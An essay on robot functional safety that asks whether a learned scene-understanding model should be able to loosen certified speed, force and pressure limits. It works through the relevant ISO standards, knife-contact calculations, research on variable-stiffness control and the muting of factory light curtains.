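# Should a Robot's Learned Scene Understanding Be Allowed to Loosen Its Safety Limits?

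## Safety-rated limits and what it means to relax them

Robots that work near people run under safety-rated limits, which are bounds on speed, force, position or separation. A control system enforces each limit, and engineers have used a functional-safety standard (a standard for protective functions that depend on electronics and software) to assess how often that system fails. The limits prevent injuries but also rule out a good deal of useful work. Trained models can now often classify what is in front of a robot and detect whether anyone is nearby. Should a model's output ever be allowed to loosen a certified limit, or only to tighten it?

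Suppose a household robot has an arm on a wheeled base, and its manufacturer took its safety limits from the standards for industrial robots, which are the most developed available. The robot's owner asks it to slice a loaf of bread and then leaves the kitchen.

Industrial practice has two main ways of letting people and moving robots share a space. One of them, power and force limiting, allows contact but keeps its force and pressure below limits for pain or injury. The knife makes the pressure limits hard to meet because its blade concentrates even a light push on a tiny area. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, a technical article on the 2025 revision of those standards, the pressure limits matter most for sharp-edged workpieces and tools.

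Speed limits can also interfere with ordinary tasks. ISO 10218-2:2025, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard for industrial robot applications, requires a reduced-speed function that limits the robot to 250 mm/s. Reduced speed is meant for situations such as manual operation, when a person is close by, and an industrial arm alone behind a fence moves much faster. A kitchen has no fence, so suppose that the manufacturer keeps the limit on all day. The robot then needs 16 seconds to cross a four-metre room. Even unhurried slicing exceeds the limit, because a blade that saws back and forth over 15 cm once a second averages 300 mm/s.

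The other industrial method, speed and separation monitoring, looks more promising. It keeps enough distance between person and robot that the robot can stop before contact, so it would not need to restrict the robot in an empty kitchen. But the method needs sensors that can confirm nobody is there, including behind the counter and just outside the door, and that are about as dependable as the limit they would switch off. A factory can install such sensors around a fixed workplace, while the household robot mostly has to rely on its cameras and a trained model.

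### Two layers of control

The robot in the kitchen has two layers of control. The certified layer enforces the safety-rated limits with a simple controller, joint encoders, torque sensors and perhaps a laser scanner. It compares a few measurements with fixed numbers and stops the motors when one is too high. It does not recognize objects such as bread. Because it does so little, engineers can list the ways it can fail and calculate how often each will happen.

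The learned layer is any trained model that interprets the scene or the task, such as a person detector or a vision-language model (a network that takes images and text together). It can tell a loaf from a hand. A student project at Carnegie Mellon University gives examples of why this matters. A fast arm movement is safe in free space but unsafe near a human hand, and pouring water is fine over a cup but not beside a power outlet. Speed and torque readings can be the same in the safe and unsafe cases, so a limit on speed or torque alone can't distinguish them.

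The same project identifies two problems with relying on a bigger model to do the separating. The model can fail in rare situations for which there is little training data, and it offers no guarantee at the moment of execution. Homes have plenty of such situations. *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) reports a list from Erikk Cass of iMerit that includes children, pets, clutter, changing light and half-hidden objects. Koetsier points out that a polished demonstration takes place under ideal conditions, so a buyer learns nothing from it about the messy cases that decide whether a robot is safe.

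Certified hardware and learned systems both fail with some probability, but somebody has calculated that probability for certified hardware. The labels "deterministic" and "probabilistic", which journalists sometimes use for the two, are therefore a little misleading. John Keilman of the Wall Street Journal used them in a 2026 report that Mint carried.

So the border between the layers depends on assessment, not technology. If a manufacturer could show that a trained person detector fails dangerously no more often than a certified sensor, the detector would belong in the certified layer. The European Union's new Machinery Regulation will cover AI components that perform safety functions, according to the magazine The Agility Effect, which gives the example of a system that recognises human beings or detects an arm reaching toward a robot.

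### Dangerous failures and performance levels

A safety function, such as a protective stop or speed monitoring, is a machine function whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury. It can fail in two ways. A broken wire may stop the robot for no reason, which is annoying but harmless. A relay contact may also weld shut and keep the motors powered after a stop command. This is a dangerous failure because the function can't act when somebody needs it, and nobody may notice the fault until then.

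Engineers express the rate of such failures as PFH_D, the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour of a safety function. ISO 13849-1, the general standard for safety-related control systems in machinery, sorts safety functions into performance levels (PL) from a to e, with e the most demanding. PL d, which is common for collaborative robots, requires among other things a PFH_D in the range

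10⁻⁷ ≤ PFH_D < 10⁻⁶ per hour.

The upper end of the PL d range corresponds to one dangerous failure in a million hours, or 114 years of continuous running, and the lower end to one in about 1,140 years. A single robot would almost never fail this way, but a fleet of 10,000 robots that each run eight hours a day accumulates 29 million hours a year. Across that fleet, the manufacturer should expect between 3 and 29 dangerous failures of a given safety function each year. Most would injure nobody, because an injury also requires a person to be in the way before a test or repair finds the fault.

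The grade also depends on how the circuit is built, how well it detects its own faults, and how designers guarded against their own mistakes. The previous edition of ISO 10218 required safety-related control functions in general to meet PL d with a "category 3" architecture, in which no single fault disables the function. The 2025 edition mostly drops this blanket rule. According to IBF Solutions, it gives a default grade for nearly every conceivable safety function, such as PL c for the emergency stop and PL d for the protective stop and for reduced speed. Designers can depart from these defaults if they do a fuller risk assessment, and very weak robots that pose no significant hazard usually need only PL b.

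Industrial standards already let the strictness of the engineering vary with the risk, but people assess that risk before the robot runs. If the learned layer could relax the limits, a model would assess the risk many times a minute while the robot was working in the kitchen.

An example from *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) suggests how far a learned layer may be from PL d. A robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day. Spread over 24 hours, that is about four an hour, roughly four million times the highest rate of dangerous failures that PL d allows. The comparison is crude because the 99% is illustrative rather than measured, most mistakes would hurt nobody, and PFH_D counts failures of a protective function, not clumsy movements. But if only one mistake in 10,000 were dangerous, the rate would still be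 about 400 times too high.

Better models will narrow this gap, and may already have done so for some tasks, but showing that they have is a separate problem. A relay's manufacturer has lifetime data and a circuit diagram, while the main evidence for a neural network is testing. If dangerous errors arrive at random at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. To support a rate below one in a million hours with 95% confidence, a test therefore has to run for about three million hours, or over 340 years of robot time, without a dangerous error. The test conditions have to resemble the homes where the robot will work, and testing arguably has to start again whenever the model is retrained.

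### Four kinds of authority

A manufacturer could give the learned layer any of four kinds of authority over a limit. The numbers in the table are invented, apart from the 250 mm/s.

| Authority | Example in the kitchen | What still bounds the arm's speed if the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tighten | The model detects a child at the door and lowers the speed cap from 250 to 100 mm/s | The cap of 250 mm/s |
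| Choose among pre-approved modes | The model switches from a "carry" mode to a "cut" mode, each with limits that engineers fixed in advance | The cap of the chosen mode |
| Relax | The model classifies the kitchen as empty and raises the cap to 1,000 mm/s | The cap of 1,000 mm/s |
| Override | The model drives the arm at 1,000 mm/s while the cap stands at 250 mm/s | Nothing |

Under tighten-only authority, the learned layer may add or strengthen restrictions but never remove or weaken a certified one. The learned layer relaxes a limit by replacing its value with a looser one, which the certified layer then enforces, and overrides a limit by making the robot exceed a value that is still in force. A working certified layer would respond to an override by stopping the motors, so overriding requires a design in which the learned layer's commands can bypass the stop. The dispute is mainly about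 relaxing limits, because almost nobody defends such a design for robots near people.

It is harder to say whether choosing among modes relaxes a limit. Industrial robots have long had several modes with different limits. *ISO 10218-1:2025*, an overview by the American standards body ANSI, describes a person choosing the mode with a selector that locks in each position, for instance by key, or with another restricted means such as an access code. Suppose a model selects the mode instead. If every approved mode is safe whoever is in the room, a wrong choice only wastes time, and there is little to object to. If engineers approved the fast mode only for an empty room, safety depends on what checks that the room is empty. If a certified sensor does, the model's selection is only a request. If the model's own output is the only check, selecting the fast mode relaxes the safety limits, however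 carefully the engineers approved that mode.

### Why the two errors differ

A model might mistake a coat on a chair for a person and tighten the limits unnecessarily, so the robot slows down and delivers the bread late. A model can also produce a false absence, a judgment that no person is present when one is. If it relaxes the limits on that basis, the robot speeds up with somebody beside it.

A small calculation gives the size of the difference. Let g be the value of the work gained when a relaxation is correct, H the extra harm to expect when it is not, and q the share of the model's "empty" outputs that are false. Relaxing pays only if (1 − q)g exceeds qH, that is, if

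q < g / (g + H).

If the expected harm is 100,000 times the value of the minute saved, the model may be wrong in at most about one in 100,000 of its "empty" outputs. This is demanding, though perhaps less so than it looks. If the kitchen is empty 99% of the time and the detector misses one person in 1,000, q is about one in 100,000, right at the threshold. But that miss rate is an average, and misses are not spread evenly. A detector that does well on standing adults may repeatedly miss a toddler on the floor behind the counter, who needs the limit most.

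I think the structural difference between the two kinds of authority also matters more than the cost ratio. If the learned layer can only tighten limits, a person is unprotected only when both layers fail. Suppose the learned layer overlooks a person once in 1,000 encounters, and the certified layer fails dangerously once in a million hours. If a daily self-test catches every such failure, each lasts 12 hours on average, so the certified layer is down about 12 millionths of the time. If the layers fail independently, both fail a person about once in 83 million encounters. If the learned layer can also relax limits, its oversight alone exposes a person to the faster robot, which happens once in 1,000 encounters. The risk is worse if the same model also plans the arm's path, because the plan won't account for a person the model has overlooked.

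The asymmetry has exceptions, because even stopping, the strictest restriction, can injure people. Some humanoid robots weigh nearly 200 pounds, according to Keilman's report, in which Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore warns that one that loses power can fall and crush someone. The German company Neura Robotics has designed its 176-pound humanoid to collapse onto itself when it cannot recover its balance. Arms on a stable base have milder versions of the problem. For example, an arm that freezes with someone's hand under its gripper keeps the hand trapped. The new ISO 10218 calls for a "normal stop" function that should not, for example, accidentally release the load, which could burn someone if the load is a pan of hot oil. Wrongly tightening a limit usually only reduces how much work the robot gets done, but somebody has to verify for each robot that slowing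 or stopping is safer.

### Two positions

Some papers argue that fixed limits cannot fit open-ended settings. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for …* (2026), which covers robots that run on foundation models (large general-purpose networks), distinguishes three kinds of safety: action safety (physical feasibility and constraints), decision safety (whether an action suits its context), and human-centered safety (people's intentions and expectations). A robot slicing bread can stay within every speed and force limit and still act wrongly because its owner is holding the loaf. The paper argues that neither static verification nor end-to-end learned policies are enough when tasks and surroundings are open-ended.

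In industry, Robotics 24/7's *Rethinking robotic safety* similarly calls for replacing static definitions of risk with dynamic ones. Amit Goel of the chip designer Nvidia told Keilman that the company's new safety system for humanoids interprets sensor data about hazards, stops the robot when conditions are unsafe and lets it keep working otherwise. Samuel Reeves of Fort Robotics, which makes safety controllers, wants robots to receive information about a person's location and pose that is reliable enough for safety decisions.

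I think the best argument on this side is that if the robot doesn't slice the bread, somebody else will, possibly an eighty-year-old with unsteady hands. Wei Ding of Noble Machines, which builds humanoids for construction sites and mines, similarly argues that work beside heavy machinery or toxic chemicals is dangerous for people, and that sending a robot may be the larger gain in safety. If so, g in the inequality above includes avoided injuries as well as minutes, and the case for tight limits weakens.

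The premises of the first position are much more common than its conclusion, and none of these sources quite calls for a model to be free to loosen a certified limit. *Modular Safety Guardrails* proposes separate monitoring and intervention layers, which could leave every certified limit unchanged. Robotics 24/7 proposes using its dynamic definitions alongside a deterministic "safety kernel" that behaves predictably even when perception fails.

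The other camp holds that only a certified shield can bound physical harm. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue*, an essay by a robotics researcher, proposes separating safety entirely from the model's decisions, so that a robot does not rely on a chatbot's logic to decide whether it can swing a heavy arm near someone's face. The essay also argues that until regulators say who is liable when a robot injures somebody, the market will reward fast deployment over careful engineering. A company that can raise a robot's speed by updating a model will be under that pressure every quarter.

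This position also has a gap. The essay's example of a layer that does not depend on the AI being right is a zone around people, but enforcing that zone requires locating them. A certified scanner can do this in a factory, but in a cluttered kitchen the best tool may well be a trained model. The layer would then be only as reliable as the model, unless it fell back on limits that apply regardless of where people are, such as a low speed at all times. At that speed, the robot would again take 16 seconds to cross the room.

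Both camps could cite Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*. It credits its robot model's ability to reason about real-world risks with safer behaviour. It also compares semantic, physical and operational safety to slices of Swiss cheese, none of them a perfect barrier, which together stop most accidents. This works only if the holes are in different places. A model that only adds restrictions is another slice, but if it can also relax the physical limits, it can weaken the physical protection whenever it wrongly judges a situation safe.

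The disagreement between the camps is partly empirical. One question is whether anyone can bound the rate of dangerous errors in a learned layer across the variety of real homes. Another is how much of the work people want from robots needs a looser limit, since a different tool or kitchen arrangement might make one unnecessary.

### Which standards reach a home robot

The 250 mm/s cap does not formally apply in a kitchen. The scope of the industrial standard, given in ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), excludes robots to which the public, people of all ages or non-professional adults may have access, such as service robots and consumer products. ANSI notes that the standard's principles can still guide the design of other robots, and the manufacturer in the bread example used them that way. ISO published the current industrial rules in February 2025, after nearly eight years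 of work according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). On 7 September 2026 the European Union listed them as harmonised standards, which gives manufacturers who follow them a legal presumption of conformity with the requirements they cover.

ISO 13482 is the ISO standard that covers robots in homes. Its 2014 edition, on personal care robots, remains in force, and ISO lists a second edition, on service robots generally, as a final draft in the approval phase. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), an automated summary of a guide in the French publication Robot Magazine, still listed the second edition as unpublished on 21 September 2026. The testing company Intertek already advertises a webinar on "EN ISO 13482:2026" in its *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, so certifiers seem to expect publication this year. UL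 3300 is the corresponding North American standard.

ISO (2024), an earlier draft of the new edition, defines a "hazardous speed" as one that creates an unacceptable risk and defines hazardous force the same way, with no number in either definition. The draft has clauses on speed control, force control, operational modes, and autonomous decisions and actions. It also borrows from other standards, and for two of them, including the one for placing safeguards according to how fast people approach, it warns that designers must consider whether the figures suit the intended users, especially elderly people and children.

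ISO is developing a standard for humanoids, ISO 25785-1, though the committee avoided that word. The standard covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether on legs or wheels. According to ISO's project proposal, the industrial robot standard does not cover the risks of mobility, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, and the service-robot standard, ISO 13482, does not address industrial sites. Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, the American trade body, told ZDNet Korea in February 2026 that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on the new standard and aimed to publish it around May 2028. Keilman's later report still gives mid-2028. The text, now a committee draft, excludes consumer and household robots and refers readers to ISO 13482 for them. A humanoid that slices bread in a private kitchen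 will therefore fall under ISO 13482 even after 2028. Another project, ISO 25874, is meant to collect requirements common to industrial and service robots, but ISO lists it as only a working draft.

European law is moving ahead of these texts. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 (INRS, 2025) and brings new requirements for autonomous mobile machines and for systems with "self-evolving behaviour", the regulation's term for certain kinds of AI. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025, found that most concentrated on physical safety, and concluded that key standards are adapting more slowly than the technology. A manufacturer that wants to let a camera raise a robot's speed cap in a home kitchen next year will have to justify much of that decision through its own risk assessment.

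## Cutting, scrubbing and cooking under contact limits

Under power and force limiting, the kitchen robot may touch its owner. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots, limits the force and pressure of that contact for each body region. These limits affect slicing bread, scrubbing a pan and frying an egg in different ways.

### Why there are two caps

The caps come from research on pain. DGUV (2019), a research report by the German Social Accident Insurance, explains that pain starts when the combined signals from nerve endings pass a threshold, whether they are a few strong signals or many weak ones. Strong signals from a few endings probably reflect a peak of pressure on a small patch of soft tissue, while many weak signals probably reflect a load spread over a large area. Robots therefore need a cap on pressure to limit the first kind of pain and a cap on force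 to limit the second. The density of pain-sensing nerve endings varies across the body, which is one reason to give each region its own limits.

The same report reproduces a curve from 2009 that gives the maximum permissible force for each contact area. Any contact below the curve is unlikely to cause severe pain or injury. In simplified form, if F_max is the force cap, p_max the pressure cap and A the contact area, and the pressure is even across that area, the permitted force is

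F = min(F_max, p_max × A).

For a broad, padded surface, p_max × A exceeds the force cap, so the force cap sets the limit. As the contact area shrinks, the pressure cap becomes the stricter limit, and the permitted force falls towards zero with the area.

### A knife against the pressure cap

Suppose the robot's bread knife presses on a finger with 10 N, about the weight of a one-kilogram mass. If the edge is 0.1 mm wide and touches the skin along 20 mm, the contact area is 2 mm², or 0.02 cm², and the pressure is 10 / 0.02 = 500 N/cm². Spread over a flat pad of 1 cm², the same force would produce only 10 N/cm². A force that nobody would notice from a padded gripper can therefore exceed a pressure limit when applied through a blade.

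The formula also implies that a pressure cap allows little force. On this edge, each newton adds 50 N/cm² of pressure, so an arbitrary cap of 200 N/cm² would allow 4 N. A freshly honed edge is much thinner than 0.1 mm, so the same cap would allow even less force. The calculation is only a rough guide, because skin bends around a blade and spreads the load a little.

Better control of the arm can't remove this conflict, because a knife cuts by applying high pressure. A blade that stayed within a pressure limit for skin along its whole edge would probably not cut through a crust.

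Limits on pressing also leave out the sliding motion of a slice. Forensic scientists have studied that motion to judge how hard an attacker must have pushed. In *The cutting edge*, they drew a serrated paring knife and a smooth-bladed Swiss Army pocket knife across piglet skin laid over gelatin. They varied the weight on the arm that held the knife and graded each cut by the layer of skin it reached. Blade type and load both matter for predicting a cut, and a household robot may pick up any knife in the drawer.

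### What happened when a robot stabbed things

At the German Aerospace Center, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (2011) measured what a robot with a sharp tool does to soft material, in *Experimental Safety Study on Soft-tissue Injury in Robotics*. They tested a scalpel, a kitchen knife, a pair of scissors, a steak knife and a screwdriver, gluing each into a rigid mount so that the mount would not flex and soften the contact. The arm weighed 14 kg, reached 1.1 m and was meant for direct work with people, according to Beciri (2010), in *Are robots with knives around humans a good idea*.

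The arm first drove the kitchen knife into a block of silicone, towards a point 8 cm inside it, at 250 mm/s, the speed that ISO 10218 then recommended for collaborative robots. With no collision reaction, the blade went in 35 mm and the contact force reached 220 N. Live Science's *Knife-Wielding Robots Could Soon Invade the Kitchen* reports that a low-level mechanism for protecting the arm stopped the motion, and that the wound would have been deep enough to reach the heart through the chest. The researchers also stabbed and cut a pig's leg, and many of those wounds were deep enough to be deadly.

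The 250 mm/s cap, which the manufacturer in the bread example adopted, does not make a knife safe. At that speed the tip travels 35 mm in about a seventh of a second.

The arm had a torque sensor in every joint, and its controller used the readings to detect unexpected contact and react. With this collision detection on, the kitchen knife went less than a quarter as deep into the silicone, according to Live Science. That is under 9 mm, a distance the knife would cover in about 35 milliseconds at constant speed, so the arm must have detected the block and stopped in roughly that time.

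Haddadin and colleagues point out that detecting a collision and reacting to it helps more with stabs than with blunt impacts. When a robot hits a hard part of the body with a blunt surface, the impact is over before any realistic robot can respond, but the risk from a free impact of this sort is very limited at speeds up to 2 m/s. A stab can kill, but it unfolds slowly enough for the robot to stop partway through.

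Contact detection still can't prevent the first few millimetres of a cut, which can be enough to reach a tendon in a hand, because the knife has to touch something before the joints register a force. Detection is harder when slicing bread than when the knife moves through empty air, because the robot expects the bread to resist. If a crust takes 15 N to cut, a detector that trips at 10 N will stop the robot on every stroke. If the engineers raise the trip point to 20 N, a finger beside the loaf also receives up to 20 N before the arm reacts, which is 1,000 N/cm² on the knife edge in the calculation above. A learned layer could help by detecting fingers and stopping the knife before it reaches them, which only tightens the limits.

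Measurements of this kind can also show that an existing limit is too strict. *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (2024) describes collision tests that used pig feet in place of human hands. The researchers varied the striking object's shape and speed, and the effective masses of the robot and the body part. They studied collisions in which the struck part is free to move away, partly to avoid overestimating their risk. If such data justify a higher limit for a rounded tool, a standards committee can raise it for every robot, so no robot needs a model to raise it during operation.

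### Scrubbing spreads the force

An 8 by 5 cm sponge has an area of 40 cm². If the robot presses it with 20 N, the average pressure is 0.5 N/cm², a thousandth of the pressure in the knife example. The pressure cap hardly matters unless the sponge slips and a hard corner of the tool makes contact.

Clamping a hand is more dangerous than bumping it. A hand bumped in open space moves away, and the force drops once the arm loses its momentum. But a hand caught between the scrubber and the wall of the sink can't move away, so the force keeps rising as long as the controller keeps driving the arm forward. The force cap is the relevant limit here, and the robot can measure force with torque sensors without recognising the hand.

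The speed cap makes scrubbing take somewhat longer. If the robot scrubs back and forth over 10 cm twice a second, the sponge averages 400 mm/s, so a 250 mm/s cap would slow it to 1.25 cycles a second. Burnt-on food may also need more force than the clamping limit permits. Soaking the pan and scrubbing for longer achieve much the same result, and saving two minutes of washing up seems a poor reason to loosen a limit meant to prevent injury.

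### Cooking falls outside the force limits

A force sensor in the robot's wrist gives the same reading for a cold pan and a hot one. The robot could rest a hot pan against someone's forearm with a force of 2 N, satisfy every contact limit, and cause a serious burn. A different standard, ISO 13732-1, covers burns from touching hot surfaces. Whether skin burns depends on how hot the surface is, how long the contact lasts and how quickly the material transfers heat. Metal transfers heat much faster than wood at the same temperature.

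Stopping also does harm when a robot arm is holding a hot pan that is touching someone, because longer contact makes the burn worse. The arm should back away instead, without tipping the pan.

Liquids need their own limits because a faster stop makes a spill more likely. When a robot carrying a pan of liquid brakes steadily with deceleration a, the liquid's surface tilts by an angle θ, where tan θ = a/g and g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 m/s². Suppose the arm carries a 24 cm pan of oil at 1 m/s and stops in half a second. The deceleration is 2 m/s², so the surface tilts by about 11.5 degrees and the oil rises about 2.4 cm at the front rim, not counting any sloshing.

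The useful limits for cooking are therefore on surface temperature, fill level, tilt and acceleration. Changing a contact-force limit affects none of these. Simple sensors can measure most of them, and a temperature-limited hob can cap some of the heat at its source. A manufacturer can also forbid cooking altogether.

### Letting a model choose the stiffness

Recent research systems give a vision-language model some say over how hard a robot pushes. They use variable impedance control, which makes the arm behave as if a spring and a damper connected it to the position it is trying to reach. The contact force is

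F = K·e + D·ė,

where e is the distance between the intended and the actual position, ė is the rate at which that distance changes, K is the stiffness of the imaginary spring and D is the damping. Suppose a hand blocks the arm 5 cm short of its target. Once everything has stopped moving, a stiffness of 1,000 N/m gives a force of 50 N, and a stiffness of 300 N/m gives 15 N. Engineers usually tune K and D by hand for each task. A model that can tell a whiteboard from a jammed drawer might choose them for tasks that nobody tuned.

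*OmniVIC* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) has the model choose stiffness and damping along three axes. The model first uses the instruction, a camera image, and the arm's speed and contact forces to classify the current phase as free motion, approach, contact or retreat. The system then searches a memory of earlier successful runs for similar instructions in the same phase, ranks them by how closely their forces and velocities match, and adds the best five to the prompt as examples. The model then outputs new stiffness and damping values. On the real arm, the model processes images about once a second, while the controller that applies the values runs 1,000 times a second.

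*CompliantVLA-adaptor* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same group, applies the method to vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions directly into robot movements. It adds a safeguard that multiplies the language model's proposed stiffness by a factor between 0.2 and 1. The factor falls when the measured force gets too high. This correction runs in the fast loop and can only reduce the proposed stiffness. The designers state that the language model is too slow to handle abnormal contacts and that they keep it off the safety-critical path.

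Both papers tested simulated robots under the same rule, which failed a run if the contact force exceeded 30 N on three consecutive readings.

| | OmniVIC | CompliantVLA-adaptor |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated tasks | 10, with 50 runs per task for each method | 8, spread over three vision-language-action models |
| Average success without the system | 27.0% | 9.86% |
| Average success with it | 61.4% | 17.29% |
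| Tasks on a real arm | Closing a drawer; moving over one ramp and over two | Pushing a 3 kg box; wiping a whiteboard |
| Force result on the real arm | No violations; all five drawer trials succeeded | Forces stayed within the safe range |

The drawer test suggests that OmniVIC's large gain comes from varying the arm's stiffness during a movement. With stiffness fixed at 1,000 N/m, the arm pushed too hard, and at 300 N/m it could not overcome the drawer's friction. When the model varied the stiffness, the arm closed the drawer gently. Zhang and colleagues also found that the system succeeded 1.59 times as often when the model adjusted stored values as when the values were copied unchanged.

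The force results are weaker evidence about safety. OmniVIC still failed 193 of its 500 simulated runs, and the reported success rates do not distinguish excessive force from other failures. Five real trials without a violation are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true violation rate of up to 45% per trial. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand with the same confidence would take about 3,000 trials without a violation. Zhang and colleagues report that CompliantVLA-adaptor improved results on seven of the eight tasks, but its average success rate was still only 17%.

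The 30 N rule is also a poor substitute for a limit that protects people. Zhang and colleagues chose it to prevent damage to objects and the robot, and described it as typical of safe interaction forces. A force of 30 N produces less than 1 N/cm² through the 40 cm² sponge but 1,500 N/cm² through the knife edge, and the simulated robot would pass in both cases. Requiring three high readings in a row filters out sensor noise, but it also lets a brief, hard knock go unrecorded.

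### Was there a fixed outer bound?

In the real-arm tests of OmniVIC, the model could set the stiffness anywhere within a range the engineers had fixed in advance, 300 to 1,000 N/m. That range limits the stiffness, but the force also depends on how far the arm is from its target. At 1,000 N/m, the force reaches 30 N when something holds the arm 3 cm from its target. At 300 N/m, it takes 10 cm to reach the same force. CompliantVLA-adaptor's correction can reduce the stiffness from 1,000 N/m to 200 N/m, and then it takes 15 cm. A softer arm gives people more room and time, but the stiffness setting doesn't cap the force in any of these cases.

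Neither paper describes a safety-rated force limit on the system or people in the workspace, and 30 N was a criterion for marking runs as failures. The experiments therefore provide almost no evidence on whether learned scene understanding should be allowed to relax certified limits.

They do show how a model's mistake could affect a person. Both prompts specify the highest stiffness for free motion, when the arm should meet nothing. If the model classifies the moment as free motion while somebody's hand is in the way, it makes the arm stiff just before contact. This is a small-scale version of a false absence. OmniVIC's prompt also specifies more stiffness along the direction of travel when the arm has to overcome resistance. That is appropriate for a sticky drawer, but a child's fingers in the drawer would also resist. Unless the model detects them in the camera image, it may make the arm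 push harder.

CompliantVLA-adaptor's fast correction would soften the arm in that situation, though never below a fifth of the stiffness the model proposed. Softness also does little in a fast, hard impact, because the moving arm already carries the energy and the impact ends before the controller can change much. To protect a person from both kinds of contact, engineers would have to limit speed and force directly and let the model set the stiffness within those limits.

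Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, a survey of research on robots that learn tasks involving sustained contact, describe an arrangement of this kind, which they call plan, parameterize, enforce:

1. A vision-language model interprets the instruction and the scene, sketches the task and writes down safety rules, such as a force threshold or an area that the robot must not touch.
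2. The system turns the sketch into formal constraints and into settings for existing skills, such as a target position, a force or a stiffness. It does not let the model command the motors directly.
3. A certified low-level layer carries out the motion and keeps force and approach within bounds, if necessary by altering the command.

Like *Modular Safety Guardrails*, the survey separates semantic safety, meaning the choice of an appropriate plan, from physical safety, and adds that a sensible plan can still end in a dangerous contact. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current models contribute to semantic safety, while the low-level layer still has to ensure physical safety. They recommend using vision and language to decide whether and where to touch something, and force or touch sensors to decide how hard.

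The model writes force thresholds in step 1 and the low-level layer enforces bounds in step 3, but it is unclear how the thresholds determine the bounds. If the layer enforces the lower of the model's threshold and a fixed one, the model can only tighten the limit. If it enforces whatever threshold the model supplies, the model can also loosen the limit, and the layer will enforce a number that may be wrong. A 5 N limit on a cable is harmless under either rule, but a judgment that a drawer needs 80 N is harmless only under the first.

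In this literature, "certified" often refers to a mathematical guarantee about a model of the robot, whereas a performance level also covers hardware failures. Contact makes even the mathematical guarantee difficult. According to the survey, the equations of motion change abruptly when an arm goes from free air to impact, or from sticking to sliding, so a proof that holds in one condition often fails in the next. Data are also scarce, since developers can't collect contact forces and near misses from the internet as they do text and pictures.

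### Which limits the three tasks need

Scrubbing needs better control within the present limits, as do wiping, closing drawers and pushing boxes, the tasks on which researchers tried the two systems. The robot has to press hard enough to do the job but soften when something unexpected happens, and a model's choice of stiffness could help with both. A manufacturer can leave the certified force cap unchanged and let the model adjust stiffness within it. If the model chooses badly, the usual result is a dirty pan or a drawer left ajar, provided that the cap is low enough to protect a hand caught between two surfaces.

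Cooking needs different limits, on heat and spilling. A learned layer may add to them, for example by recognising that a pan has been on the hob and treating it as hot until a sensor shows otherwise. Loosening the contact limits would barely help the robot cook, since stirring a sauce takes very little force.

Cutting is the only one of the three tasks that a looser limit would make possible, and the limit that matters is pressure. The speed cap has little effect, since slowing the 15 cm sawing stroke to 250 mm/s only lengthens a one-second cycle to 1.2 seconds. But a blade can't cut under any pressure limit that protects skin, so raising the limit a little doesn't help, and the robot has to use the knife with the limit effectively switched off. That can be reasonable if the blade cannot reach anybody, either because of a guard or because nobody is near. The decision to lift the limit depends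 entirely on whether a hand is within reach, and a model's skill at judging bread has no bearing on that.

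## Muting and field switching in factories

Factories also have to lift protection at moments when nobody is within reach, for example where a conveyor carries goods into a fenced machine. The fence needs an opening for pallets, and a person could walk through it too. Engineers often protect the opening with a light curtain, a row of parallel light beams that stops the machine when something breaks a beam. Pallets also break the beams, so the control system has to suspend the curtain while they pass and restore it afterwards.

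ISO 13849 defines muting as the "temporary automatic suspension" of a safety function by the safety-related parts of the control system, according to *Functional safety*, an article by the German sensor maker SICK. Certified safety systems therefore already relax protection according to context, but the certified layer itself makes that change.

### A pallet passes the light curtain

Siemens' *Sequential Muting of a Light Curtain with S7-1500* (2021), a worked example for one of the company's safety controllers, places four light-beam sensors along the conveyor, two outside the curtain and two inside. SICK's white paper *Protecting Automated Loading and Unloading Points* (Dietrich, Soranno and colleagues, 2017) gives suitable distances. The first two sensors should be more than 250 mm apart, and the second and third should each be less than 200 mm from the curtain. The distance between the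 outermost two should be more than 500 mm but less than the length of the load.

Suppose a load 1,200 mm long moves at 200 mm/s. Sensors 1 and 2 are 450 mm and 150 mm in front of the curtain, and sensors 3 and 4 are 150 mm and 500 mm behind it.

| Time | What happens | Curtain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The front of the load blocks sensor 1 | Active |
| 1.5 s | The front blocks sensor 2; muting starts and a lamp lights | Muted |
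| 2.25 s | The load enters the curtain and the machine keeps running | Muted |
| 3 s and 4.75 s | The front blocks sensors 3 and 4 | Muted |
| 6 s and 7.5 s | The rear of the load clears sensors 1 and 2 | Muted |
| 8.25 s | The rear clears the curtain | Muted |
| 9 s | The rear clears sensor 3 and muting ends | Active |

The controller checks the order and timing of the sensor signals throughout. Sensor 2 must respond within a set time after sensor 1, and sensor 4 within a set time after sensor 3. Dietrich and colleagues give 4 seconds as the maximum for this interval. All four sensors must be blocked at once before sensor 1 clears, and a separate timer limits how long muting can last in total. If any check fails, the controller ends muting and stops both the conveyor and the machine.

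A person walking in alone can't easily reproduce this sequence, because a body is perhaps 300 mm deep and can't block sensors 950 mm apart at the same time. Schneider Electric's *Additional signal sequence diagram* shows a simpler case with two sensors, in which a person blocks one muting sensor and then walks into the curtain, so muting never starts and the machine stops.

The rules behind these designs come largely from IEC 61496-1, the standard for light curtains and similar devices. ABB's *AC500-S safety user manual* reproduces its muting clauses. Muting must be started by at least two independent, hard-wired signals. At least two must also be able to end it, and it ends as soon as the first of them changes. Muting can't start once the curtain has tripped, so a late signal can't cancel a stop that a person has caused.

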